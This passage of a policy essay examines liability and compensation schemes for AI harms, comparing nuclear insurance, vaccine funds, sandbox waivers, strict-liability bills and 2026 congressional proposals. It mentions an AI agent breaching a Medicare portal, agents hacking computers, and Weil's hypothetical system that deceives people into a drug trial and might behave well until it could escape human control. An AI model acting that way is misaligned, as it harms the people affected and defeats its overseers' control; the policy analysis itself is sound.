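The Congressional Research Service (2018) explains that, in return for the cap, reactor owners must accept all liability to the public and waive most of their legal defences. After a serious accident, a neighbour would not have to prove carelessness or work out whether the owner or a supplier had caused the leak.

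The scheme worked well after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Insurers had money ready by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. They advanced living expenses to evacuated families and later reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. They paid about $71 million in all, including legal costs, although the last lawsuit ended only in 2003.

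That accident drew on only the first layer, and no American accident has yet reached the second. The owner of Japan's Fukushima plant has paid several times $16 billion in compensation since the 2011 disaster there, so a severe accident in the United States could easily exceed the cap.

### Tran's case for a sandbox fund

Tran argues that when a sandbox suspends a rule, it weakens a negligence claim. A patient injured in Utah's Doctronic trial would face this problem. Tran adds that even a waiver of fines can hurt a claimant, because a court may read it as official acceptance of the conduct. The argument about fines is less convincing under the EU's AI Act, where the rule stays in force.

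Causation is also hard to prove, because even a model's developers often cannot explain why it produced a particular output. Several companies may have supplied the data, the model and the finished product, some of them inside the sandbox and others outside it under different rules. Tran concludes that strict liability also works poorly, because a claimant must still trace the harm to someone, and because it makes companies pay for behaviour they could neither predict nor control. The second objection, about fairness, would also apply to blasting, yet courts make blasting companies pay for accidents that no amount of care would have prevented.

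Software logs also weaken the argument from opacity. A patient can use a program's log to show that it renewed the wrong drug without knowing why it did. OpenAI worked out from its records what its agent had done to the Australian Medicare site, and a court could do the same. Requiring companies in a sandbox to keep complete logs, and presuming causation when logs are missing, would solve much of this problem without a fund.

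Tran then argues that some AI harm is too widespread for one company to repair, and that start-ups could not pay for it even if a court held them responsible. Tran compares this to pollution, where many small contributions cause damage that has no single culprit, and where governments have added public compensation schemes to the principle that the polluter pays.

Finally, Tran argues that the state shares responsibility because it designs the trial, sets the benchmarks, supervises the company and promotes the expected benefits. But most sandbox laws do not address whether the state should pay for harm, and Utah's law disclaims responsibility outright.

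Supervision alone is a weak reason to make the state compensate victims. Governments license drivers and inspect restaurants without compensating everyone hurt in a crash or sickened by food poisoning. The argument is much stronger when the state has lifted a rule that would have protected the victim, so it fits Doctronic's trial better than a European one.

Tran draws on these points to propose a publicly financed no-fault fund that would work alongside existing liability. Tran treats compensation and deterrence as separate tasks, so the fund could pay victims while other rules deter companies. Companies might also be more open about accidents if they did not fear hostile lawsuits, and regulators could use a record of claims to see which trials were going wrong. Countries have recently set up similar schemes quickly. In December 2019, 28 countries had national no-fault programmes for vaccine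 injuries, and within two years more than 130 had one for COVID-19 vaccines.

The proposal leaves others to set the contributions and the size of the awards. Tran also concedes that existing liability rules have not demonstrably held back AI innovation. This weakens the vaccine parallel, because Congress acted only after manufacturers had stopped making vaccines.

### From discrimination to mass casualties

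The main examples of widespread harm in Tran's paper are discrimination, disinformation and loss of privacy, and none of these examples involves deaths. The paper does not address whether the fund could also deal with a disaster that killed thousands.

In one respect, a fund would suit mass casualties better than disinformation. Its administrators need to know who qualifies and how much to pay. Hospitals can count the dead and injured, but nobody could list everyone misled by a disinformation campaign or put a price on what each had lost.

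A sandbox fund would struggle to raise enough money to compensate the victims of a catastrophe. If hiring software in a trial unfairly rejected 10,000 applicants, a fund could pay each of them $5,000 for a total of $50 million. If a trial killed 10,000 people, death awards at the vaccine programme's modest rate of $250,000 each would total $2.5 billion, excluding survivors' care. The vaccine fund could just about cover this, but it has collected tax on millions of doses for decades. If 100 sandbox companies each contributed $50,000 a year, they would raise $5 million a year, enough for 20 death awards at the same rate.

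Tran's argument about the state's responsibility applies to deaths at least as strongly as to discrimination, but the argument about small companies applies less well. Tran wants the fund to act partly as a subsidy, so that start-ups can experiment without fear of ruin. More competition may justify that subsidy when the risk is a biased hiring tool. But if a trial could kill thousands, a start-up's inability to compensate the victims is a good reason not to let it run the trial. A sandbox fund could reasonably cover accidents with dozens of victims, perhaps hundreds. Beyond that, the government would have to pay from general taxation.

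### What vaccines and reactors have that an AI trial lacks

Manufacturers test vaccines in controlled trials before regulators approve them, and doctors watch for side effects afterwards. Officials therefore know roughly how often each injury occurs, which lets them write the table of covered injuries and set the vaccine tax that funds compensation. AI sandbox trials take place before anyone has comparable information about a system's harms, and are often run to collect it.

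A narrow trial could still have its own table of presumed injuries. For instance, regulators could presume that software that renews prescriptions caused a listed drug reaction if the reaction appeared within 30 days of a renewal. Pharmacists already know which reactions to list, but nobody could write a comparable list for a general-purpose agent with internet access.

Vaccine injuries also happen separately, and the programme has paid about 320 claims a year on average, so a steady tax can cover the payments. A fault in a widely used AI model could injure all its victims in the same week. Vaccine recipients get some protection in return for the risk, while outsiders harmed by an AI trial get nothing from it.

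A reactor stays in one place and has one licensed owner, so everyone knows in advance who will pay. An AI model may have one developer, a second company that adapts it and a third that sells the result. In the later paper, Tran doubts whether lawmakers could sensibly choose one of them to bear all the liability, especially when the seller may be a small firm in a poor country. Germany and Austria made a related objection to the Paris Convention, arguing that making the operator pay for everything lets a careless supplier escape liability. Sandboxes avoid part of this problem because the agreement names the company, the product and the dates. But the agreement would be of little help if someone copied the model and used it elsewhere.

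The nuclear industry also has many more members to share the cost of an accident. If five leading AI developers had to split $15 billion equally after an accident, each would owe $3 billion. A company as well funded as Anthropic could probably pay that in a good year, but the accident might scare investors away from all five companies just when they needed the money. Reactor owners face less of that risk because people keep buying electricity.

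Kierans and colleagues nevertheless consider nuclear energy the closest parallel to frontier AI. Some critics stress the differences between AI and nuclear weapons, and they reply that they are comparing AI with nuclear power stations. They also recognise that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem less clear than those of a nuclear accident. An insurer needs some estimate of both to set a premium.

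### Trout's insurance proposals

Cristian Trout, a researcher who now works for an AI insurance start-up, has developed the nuclear comparison furthest. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes rules for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer alone would be liable for them, even if it had not been careless, but only up to a cap, and it would have to carry insurance.

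Trout points out that bankruptcy already limits what a company can lose, so a legal cap on liability need not make it more reckless. A company with $50 billion has nothing more to lose once damages pass that amount. If the law sets the cap well above what the company could pay and makes it insure the difference, the company has more reason to take care than before. He suggests that raising the cap much beyond $200 billion would discourage companies from building models but would not improve safety.

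The argument depends on someone being willing to sell the insurance. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reports that insurers were refusing to sell OpenAI and Anthropic enough cover even for lawsuits much smaller than those a catastrophe would bring. Trout's preferred solution is a mutual, a non-profit insurer that AI companies would own together. If they failed to form one, the government could make them buy catastrophe cover and push insurers to provide it through a joint company.

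Trout expects such an insurer to behave rather like a regulator, because it would lose money whenever a client had an accident. Nuclear insurers inspect plants and rate their safety. The plant owners' mutual insurer also requires its members to join an industry body. That body once helped force out a utility's chief executive by sharing its unheeded warnings with the utility's board and the regulator.

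Insurers may also judge rare risks better than officials do. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 years of a reactor's operation, while the latest government report estimated once in 20,000. The insurers were roughly right. This is only one example, though, and nuclear technology changed much more slowly than AI does.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort for risks that no insurer would take. Developers of models above a certain size would have to pay a fee for every training run, based on the estimated risk. In the nuclear scheme, the government instead based fees on a reactor's maximum power, so an owner could not lower them by running the plant more safely.

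The estimates would come from a regular survey of experts, including the developers. Since developers would want to understate the danger, Trout would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which pays people more for answers that are more common than respondents predicted. Suppose respondents expect 15% of the group to call a certain disaster likely, but 30% do. Each of the 30% earns a score of log(30/15), which is positive. The other 70% each earn log(70/85), which is negative, because respondents had expected 85% to give that answer. If most others answer honestly, each respondent earns the most by doing the same. The government could also ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee.

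This method rewards people for reporting what they believe, but it cannot make their beliefs correct. If no expert has a good idea how likely an AI catastrophe is, the survey's estimate will also be poor. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

The fees would help pay for safety research through a matching formula that favours projects with many backers. In the usual version, the government adds up the square roots of the contributions to a project, squares the result, and tops up the project's funding to that amount. If four developers each gave a project $1 million, it would receive $16 million, including $12 million from the government. If one developer gave the whole $4 million, the government would add nothing. The formula suits safety research because every developer benefits from the research, so each is tempted to let the others pay for it.

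### Whether a fund subsidises risk

One objection to public compensation is that it lets companies keep the profits from a risky trial while taxpayers cover the losses. Tran takes this objection seriously in the later paper, noting that commercial AI does not clearly benefit the public as vaccines do, but finds the case for public money stronger in sandboxes, where the government is deeply involved in the trial. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes a related danger called "charity hazard", in which companies take less care because they expect the government to rescue them.

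Refusing to set up a fund does not remove that expectation because, as Trout argues, governments cannot credibly promise to abandon the victims of a major disaster or let a vital industry collapse. Companies already get this implicit protection for free. A fund at least lets the government charge for it and attach conditions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests security and transparency requirements. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the think tank CSIS, calls on Congress to prepare a layered backstop for losses that the private market cannot absorb.

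Premiums can also preserve a company's incentive to take care. A trial with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 billion of harm has an expected cost of $1 million, which would be a fair premium before expenses. Halving the risk would save the company $500,000. If the company could not afford the premium, the state could still pay for a trial of great public value, but it would have to do so openly.

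There is some evidence that this works. After American states in the 1910s made employers liable for workplace injuries regardless of fault, insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers. Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, according to Trout, although machines and working practices improved in those years for other reasons too.

Such schemes work only if the price reflects the risk, and public schemes tend to charge flat rates. FindLaw's *Summary of Current Issues in the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* explains that Congress originally taxed each vaccine according to its risk, at $4.56 a dose for those against whooping cough. The present rate of 75 cents per disease gives a manufacturer no reward for a safer product. Official risk estimates can also be very wrong. If one were off by as much as the 1970s nuclear report was, the fair premium in the example above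 would be $50 million instead of $1 million.

The Price-Anderson system has earned the US government a modest net income, which *Underwriting the Agent Economy* presents as a success. But the country has never had an accident large enough to reach the liability cap, so the income does not show that the fees were high enough.

A second way to keep companies careful is to make careless ones repay the fund. The fund would pay victims promptly, before any trial, and then sue the company to recover the money if it had been negligent or had broken its sandbox agreement. In that suit, the fund could use the regulator's records, which an injured person might never see. This is better than letting an insurer refuse to pay when its client was grossly negligent, which Trout lists among the tools insurers use to discipline clients. Refusing to pay punishes the company but may leave the victims with nothing.

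A fund that pays out $500 million cannot recover the money from a start-up worth $5 million, so companies would still need insurance or a deposit before a sandbox trial began. The state may also be reluctant to sue over a sandbox trial it approved, because the evidence would show what its own officials had missed, so an independent body should decide when to sue.

### What a fund cannot repair

Even a fund with unlimited money could repair only some kinds of harm.

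| Harm from a trial | Could a fund find the victims? | Could money restore what they lost? |
|---|---|---|
| Software unfairly refuses loans | Mostly, from the company's records | Largely |
| An agent copies and leaks medical records | Yes | No, but it could pay for distress and any fraud |
| Disinformation changes the result of an election | No | No |
| A faulty product permanently disables someone | Yes | No, but it could pay for care and lost earnings |
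| An engineered disease kills many thousands | Mostly | No, but it could support their families |

Compensation for a death can keep the victim's family in their home, which is a good reason to pay it, but it does nothing for the person who died. A government does not make a potentially lethal trial acceptable by setting aside money for the families, and the same is true of trials that could permanently disable people or expose their secrets.

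Some disasters would also overwhelm the funds. Trout cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States roughly $16 trillion, which is a thousand times the nuclear industry's pool and more than two years of federal spending. If an AI model helped someone start a similar pandemic, the government could pay each family only a small part of its loss, and it would have to raise the money by taxing or borrowing from a population that included the victims.

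In the most extreme cases, an AI system might kill most of humanity or permanently escape human control. Trout notes that governments, like companies, are judgment-proof against existential risks. There might be no court to award compensation and nobody left to receive it.

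## Strict liability for catastrophic harm: the opposite proposal

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, wants AI developers to bear the cost of a disaster, rather than have a compensation fund spread it across the industry or taxpayers. In July 2026 it published a model bill for US states to adopt. The bill would hold the developer of a frontier model liable for damages from a catastrophe, however careful the developer had been. This strict liability would begin at roughly the threshold above which Illinois's SB 3444 would have removed developers' liability.

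### What the model bill does

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would classify the development, training and release of frontier models as an "abnormally dangerous activity", the legal category that includes blasting. A judge could in principle add frontier AI to this category without a new statute, but *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) notes that courts rarely extend the list. Courts also usually refuse to apply this kind of strict liability to a manufacturer once the dangerous product is in someone else's control. A company that blasts rock must pay for damage from flying debris even without proof that it was careless, but the dynamite's manufacturer generally doesn't have to. The bill would make the developer strictly liable even when a customer was using the model.

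A harm is catastrophic under the bill if it involves any of these:

- the deaths of at least 100 people;
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of anything else vital to the state's security, economy, health or safety;
- more than $1 billion of property damage.

Deaths, injuries and property damage can add up to the threshold over 12 months, so a developer whose models caused ten deaths a month for a year would reach it without any single disaster. Unlike the state laws on frontier models, the bill doesn't require a weapon, an act resembling a crime or a loss of control. It would therefore cover a frontier model's repeated dosing mistakes if they killed 100 patients.

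Only frontier developers would pay, meaning companies that have done a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations and control a model capable of catastrophic harm. If several of them built on one another's work, each could owe the whole sum and then sue the others for their shares. Hospitals, app makers, cloud providers, universities and ordinary users would face no liability under the bill, though existing law would still apply to them. A developer could not use a contract to pass the cost to its customers or force victims into arbitration, and it could not defend itself by showing that the model had acted on its own.

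Under the bill, a developer that publishes model weights is liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes in the five years after release, even if somebody else has altered the model. But the bill's general rule covers all catastrophic harm, foreseeable or not, with no five-year limit. A developer would argue that the narrower clause replaces the general one. If a court agreed, a developer could reduce its liability by publishing the weights, even though this is the only kind of release that can't be reversed.

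The main reason for dropping the requirement to prove fault is secrecy. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) argues that victims cannot show carelessness, or even a defect, when a few laboratories keep the records of design, training and safety decisions secret. A companion bill, the *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), takes the more familiar approach of requiring a defect. It would treat the developer as the manufacturer and give courts a list of factors for deciding whether a model is defective (Future of Life Institute, 2026).

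The strict liability bill does not exempt trials supervised by a regulator. It covers development and training as well as release, so it would apply to tests before a launch. It would also avoid the problem that Utah's waiver creates for a Doctronic patient.

However, the bill doesn't require developers to carry insurance or take precautions. Its findings describe harm too large for any victim or business customer to absorb or insure against, and most developers couldn't absorb it either. The state's attorney general could seek penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no cap if the catastrophe involved critical infrastructure. But because the bill only makes developers liable for harm, they probably couldn't violate it before the harm happens.

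### The limit on what damages can deter

The economist Steven Shavell argued in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that strict liability leads a company to take too little care when the possible damages exceed its assets, because it pays nothing for harm beyond that amount.

Suppose a developer worth $50 billion is about to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. A $2 billion safeguard would cut the chance to 0.5%. That would reduce the expected harm to society by 0.5% of $1 trillion, or $5 billion, so the developer ought to buy the safeguard. But the developer can lose at most $50 billion, so the safeguard would reduce its own expected loss by only $250 million, and it doesn't buy it.

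Strict liability does not solve this. Shavell showed that fault liability can give a company in this position more reason to take care than strict liability does, because a company that takes proper care then owes nothing. Under fault liability, buying the safeguard would remove the whole 1% risk of losing $50 billion, an expected saving of $500 million. That is still far too little to justify the purchase, and the company would get this saving only if the court agreed that a careful developer would have bought the safeguard.

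If a regulator also fines developers that skip the safeguard, and catches half of them, the developer will buy the safeguard only if half the fine plus the $250 million is at least $2 billion. The fine must therefore be at least $3.5 billion.

| Rule | What the developer saves by buying the safeguard | Does it spend $2 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | $250 million | No |
| Fault liability, if skipping the safeguard is careless | $500 million | No |
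| Strict liability and a $3.5 billion fine, detected half the time | $2 billion | Only just |
| Strict liability, if the developer could pay $1 trillion | $5 billion | Yes |

The necessary fine depends heavily on how often the regulator catches developers that skip the safeguard. A fine of $1.75 billion would be enough if it caught all of them, but the fine would have to be $17.5 billion if it caught one in ten.

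A fine can work where damages fail because the developer owes it for skipping a required safeguard, even if nothing goes wrong. The regulator can therefore impose it while the developer is still solvent and the courts are still open. But fines have the same limit as damages when a company is too small to pay them. A start-up worth $500 million would have no more to lose from a $3.5 billion fine than from a $1 trillion lawsuit. To control a company like that, the regulator would need the power to refuse permission beforehand.

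At the other extreme, a developer worth more than $400 billion would buy the $2 billion safeguard without any fine, since 0.5% of its value would exceed the price. Anthropic's valuation in May 2026 was more than twice that threshold. Liability may do more to restrain the richest laboratories than the example suggests, provided that a catastrophe would cost their shareholders everything. But even these companies would not buy every worthwhile safeguard. Suppose a $10 billion safeguard would halve a 1% risk of a pandemic costing $16 trillion. It would reduce society's expected losses by $80 billion, but a company worth $900 billion would not buy it, because its own expected losses would fall by only $4.5 billion.

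A fine also requires a rule, so someone must decide in advance which safeguard is necessary. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell observed that companies often know more about their own risks than regulators do, which favours liability, while a company's inability to pay favours regulation. Both considerations apply strongly to frontier AI. Van der Merwe and colleagues would use both tools but would probably choose regulation if they could use only one. They point out that judges sometimes limit "enormous" liability even when a company could pay more.

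### Weil's punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who criticised SB 3444, also wants strict liability for frontier developers. He accepts that ordinary damages cannot deter a harm too large for anyone to pay for. His paper *Your AI Breaks It?* therefore proposes charging developers for the risk of catastrophe when their systems cause smaller accidents.

Weil's example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a drug with dangerous side effects. The system cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some fall seriously ill. Neither the developer nor the drug company wanted this. The patients can claim for their injuries, but Weil would also have the court add punitive damages for the much larger disaster that the same tendency to deceive might have caused. A more capable system might have behaved perfectly until it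 had a chance to escape human control.

The proposal depends on how many near misses there are for each catastrophe. If there are 1,000, courts can account for a $1 trillion catastrophe by awarding an average of $1 billion in each near miss, which a $50 billion developer can pay. If there are only ten, the awards must average $100 billion, which is more than the developer is worth. Even if courts took all $50 billion every time, ten awards would cover only half of the harm. Weil acknowledges this limit, and thinks that if near misses turn out to be rare, the government may need to approve models before release, as it does with drugs.

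American courts would struggle to make such awards under existing law. Most states allow punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that awards more than nine times the actual damages will rarely be constitutional. If the patients' injuries totaled $2 million, the usual ceiling would be $18 million, far below the $1 billion in the calculation. Somebody would also have to estimate the size of a disaster that didn't happen, and Weil wants technical researchers to develop methods for this.

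Developers might also respond badly, by training models to avoid visible small failures without making a large one less likely, or by settling quickly with anyone who has evidence of a near miss. Some near misses would never reach a court. OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal was the kind of warning Weil has in mind, but Services Australia's claim was so weak that there may have been no lawsuit in which to award punitive damages.

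A sandbox makes this harder to balance because regulators want companies to find and report near misses during a trial, and a company might report fewer if each report could lead to a $1 billion award. But Weil's method can make a developer pay for catastrophic risk only after a near miss, so a sandbox that shielded developers from lawsuits would remove his remedy where accidents are most informative.

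### What a sandbox gives up when it waives a fine

The EU's bargain of waiving fines but keeping liability is sensible for ordinary harm. Take the same $50 billion developer, and suppose a $2 million safeguard would halve a 1% chance of $1 billion of harm. The safeguard saves $5 million in expected damages, so the developer would buy it even without the threat of a fine, and waiving the fine loses little. When the possible harm is $1 trillion, preserving liability is worth much less, because the developer can pay at most a twentieth of the damages, and only the fine would have changed its decision.

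Actual fines are far below $3.5 billion. New York's maximum is $3 million for a repeat violation. The AI Act's maximum, 3% of worldwide turnover, reaches $3.5 billion only for a company with a turnover of about $117 billion. Waiving such small fines hardly changes the incentives for catastrophic risk, but only because the fines were already inadequate.

To avoid fines under Article 57(12), a developer must also follow its sandbox plan. If the plan includes the $2 billion safeguard and the developer skips it, the regulator can still fine the developer. The waiver matters for safeguards missing from the plan, including any that the developer knew about and the regulator didn't.

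Supporters of sandboxes can reply that a regulator doesn't need to punish a developer for skipping a safeguard if it can refuse to let the trial start until the safeguard is in place. The developer must then either buy the safeguard or give up the trial, and either choice prevents the danger. This works even against the $500 million start-up that could ignore a fine.

The reply is right in principle, but it requires the regulator's staff to understand the model well enough to know, before the trial begins, which safeguard is missing. A national authority supervising a few sandbox companies may have nobody with that expertise.

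The regulator must also see what is happening while there is still time to act. A monthly report would come too late to stop a computer worm that spreads in an hour. The regulator would need live access to the company's logs, staff on call at night, and automatic limits that stop the system without a human decision. Even OpenAI, with full access to its own records, was slow to notice the Medicare breach.

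Regulators also differ in their legal authority to stop a trial. Utah can end an agreement at will, which is the power a regulator needs if supervision is to replace fines. The EU's power to suspend a trial is narrower. The SANDBOX Act's director could not revoke a waiver just because a trial had become dangerous, so supervision under that bill cannot replace fines.

A regulator with the power to stop a trial may be reluctant to use it. Van der Merwe and colleagues consider lawsuits less vulnerable to industry influence than regulation because many different courts decide them. A sandbox supervisor is more exposed to that influence than most regulators, because it chose the company, helped write the plan and would share the embarrassment of a failed trial. It would help to have a separate team decide on suspensions, and to have the trial stop automatically after certain events unless an official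 signs an order to continue.

Finally, ending the trial has to end the danger too. If a developer also uses the model internally, or someone has stolen the weights, closing the sandbox leaves most of the risk in place.

### Truby's liability-free trials

The legal scholar Jon Truby and several co-authors propose strict liability on the open market and freedom from liability in a sandbox. The Regulatory Review's *Creating a Safe Testing Space for High-Risk AI* describes their proposal, which responded to earlier EU plans for strict liability. Developers would test their systems under a regulator's supervision "without liability", and liability would become a question only after successful testing.

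They argue that strict liability works badly for AI that is hard to test. If nobody can predict what a system will do, a developer that must pay for any harm it causes may not build it, so the rule amounts to a ban. A supervised trial lets the developer find faults before release, while the regulator learns about the product. Strict liability on release then gives the developer a strong reason to fix those faults. They cite the data protection sandbox run by Britain's Information Commissioner's Office, where many participants said they were highly satisfied.

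The incentive after release is an advantage, because a developer that leaves the sandbox knowing about a fault will pay for the injuries the fault causes and so cannot treat a successful trial as the end of its responsibility. Participants' satisfaction is weaker evidence, because it measures how companies felt about the help they received and provides little information about people whom a trial might injure.

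The proposal removes liability at the stage when the developer knows least about the system. If a sandboxed agent shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital would bear the loss, although the developer would be strictly liable for the same accident a month after release. This would be tolerable if the trial used only simulated patients and copies of websites, since it could harm few outsiders, but the developer would then need little relief from liability. Truby and his co-authors acknowledge that their approach draws on fintech and may need more research before regulators apply it broadly to AI.

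Europe has since taken the opposite approach, and a national government could not offer Truby's bargain for claims under the new Product Liability Directive unless EU law changed.

### Objections to strict liability

Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove carelessness, but they must still show that the model caused their injury. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank details. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which model. If a terrorist consulted three unrelated models and a textbook while making a weapon, each developer would blame the others. The institute's rule on shared liability covers developers that built on one another's work, not unrelated developers whose models the same criminal used.

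Insurance would correct the developer's incentives if insurers could sell enough of it. Full cover against a 1% chance of $1 trillion of harm would cost at least $10 billion. The $2 billion safeguard would halve that premium, so the developer would buy it. But no insurer could pay $1 trillion, and the model bill has no liability cap or insurance pool to make the risk manageable. Weil rejects the nuclear industry's cap because he sees it as a way to compensate victims rather than prevent catastrophes. That criticism is weaker if lawmakers set the cap above what the developer could pay, as Trout proposes.

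The usual worry about small companies applies less to this bill, because a start-up that builds an app on somebody else's frontier model would owe nothing under it. The rule could still cover a small laboratory that trains its own large model, and as computing gets cheaper, more companies will cross the 10²⁶ threshold. The bill puts that number in square brackets so that states can choose another. Raising it would spare small laboratories but could also exempt some dangerous models.

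A more serious concern is that strict liability could keep useful models off the market, because developers do not collect all the benefits of their products. Weil argues that strict liability would slow development only when the expected harm approached the benefits, which is when society should want developers to slow down. But suppose a model would bring $10 billion of benefits to patients and hospitals, its developer could earn $2 billion in profit from it, and its expected harm was $3 billion. Releasing it would leave society $7 billion better off, yet a developer that had to pay for all the harm would not release it. Raising prices would help only if customers could pay for benefits that often go to others. A government that adopted strict liability might therefore need to subsidise such models.

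Developers might also move somewhere more lenient. Moving to another state would achieve little, because the model bill applies if the harm reaches a resident of the state that enacted it or if people there can use the developer's model. Moving abroad could be more effective, because Weil notes that a foreign developer would still be liable for harm in the United States, but a court would struggle to collect from a company with no substantial assets in the country. He suggests treaties under which countries would enforce one another's judgments.

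### The federal drafts of autumn 2026

Washington is now debating liability as an alternative to regulation as well as an addition to it. The White House's legislative framework in March opposed holding developers responsible for other people's misuse of their tools and warned against open-ended liability, according to The Fulcrum. By October, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks were arguing that existing liability law would work better than new safety rules. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reported that legal experts doubted whether existing law was strong enough, because few precedents settle how careful developers must be or how they should share responsibility with users. If the experts are right, relying on existing law would give developers considerable relief from liability without new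 legislation.

Several members of Congress wanted to change that law, as two earlier proposals had also sought to do. The AI LEAD Act would let people bring claims against developers, including strict liability claims, as Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains. The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft, would impose a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

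In September, Ted Cruz, the sponsor of the SANDBOX Act, was negotiating a new bill with Senate majority leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, cites a Reuters report that the bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not published the bill's text.

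For very large harms, the power to block a release is the more important part of that plan, because it doesn't depend on what the developer can pay. A duty of care enforced only through lawsuits after a disaster would leave the $50 billion company with too little reason to buy its safeguard. The plan would also override state AI laws, so depending on its wording, a federal duty of care might replace strict liability in a state that had adopted the institute's model bill.

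A Senate hearing on 30 September examined AI agents that break into computers. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties argued that liability would give companies more incentive to prevent such attacks. The hearing's chairman, the Republican Josh Hawley, was at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy then introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking. If criminal liability reached individual executives, it could deter where damages cannot, because executives could still go to prison if their company went bankrupt. Like Weil's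 punitive damages, it would also apply after an intrusion that had done little harm.

On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act (the full title given in the press release carried by Targeted News Service). It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. An organisation in Services Australia's position would benefit if the final version let it recover the cost of investigating and repairing its systems without proving that the developer intended the intrusion. On the same day, Senator Maria Cantwell proposed a framework combining developer accountability with mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing, according to Stiffler (2026), in *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*.

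The White House also took a firmer tone that week. Eastland reports that its new AI task force told companies on 9 October that they must disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm, but did not specify the consequences if they didn't. At the end of October, Weil (2026) argued in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* that Congress or the states would have to change the law before companies were truly accountable for their agents or for catastrophic risks.

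The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that they are preparing legislation on company liability and mandatory independent testing of advanced models. Testing could reveal a missing safeguard before a model caused harm, but someone would still need the power to make the developer add it.
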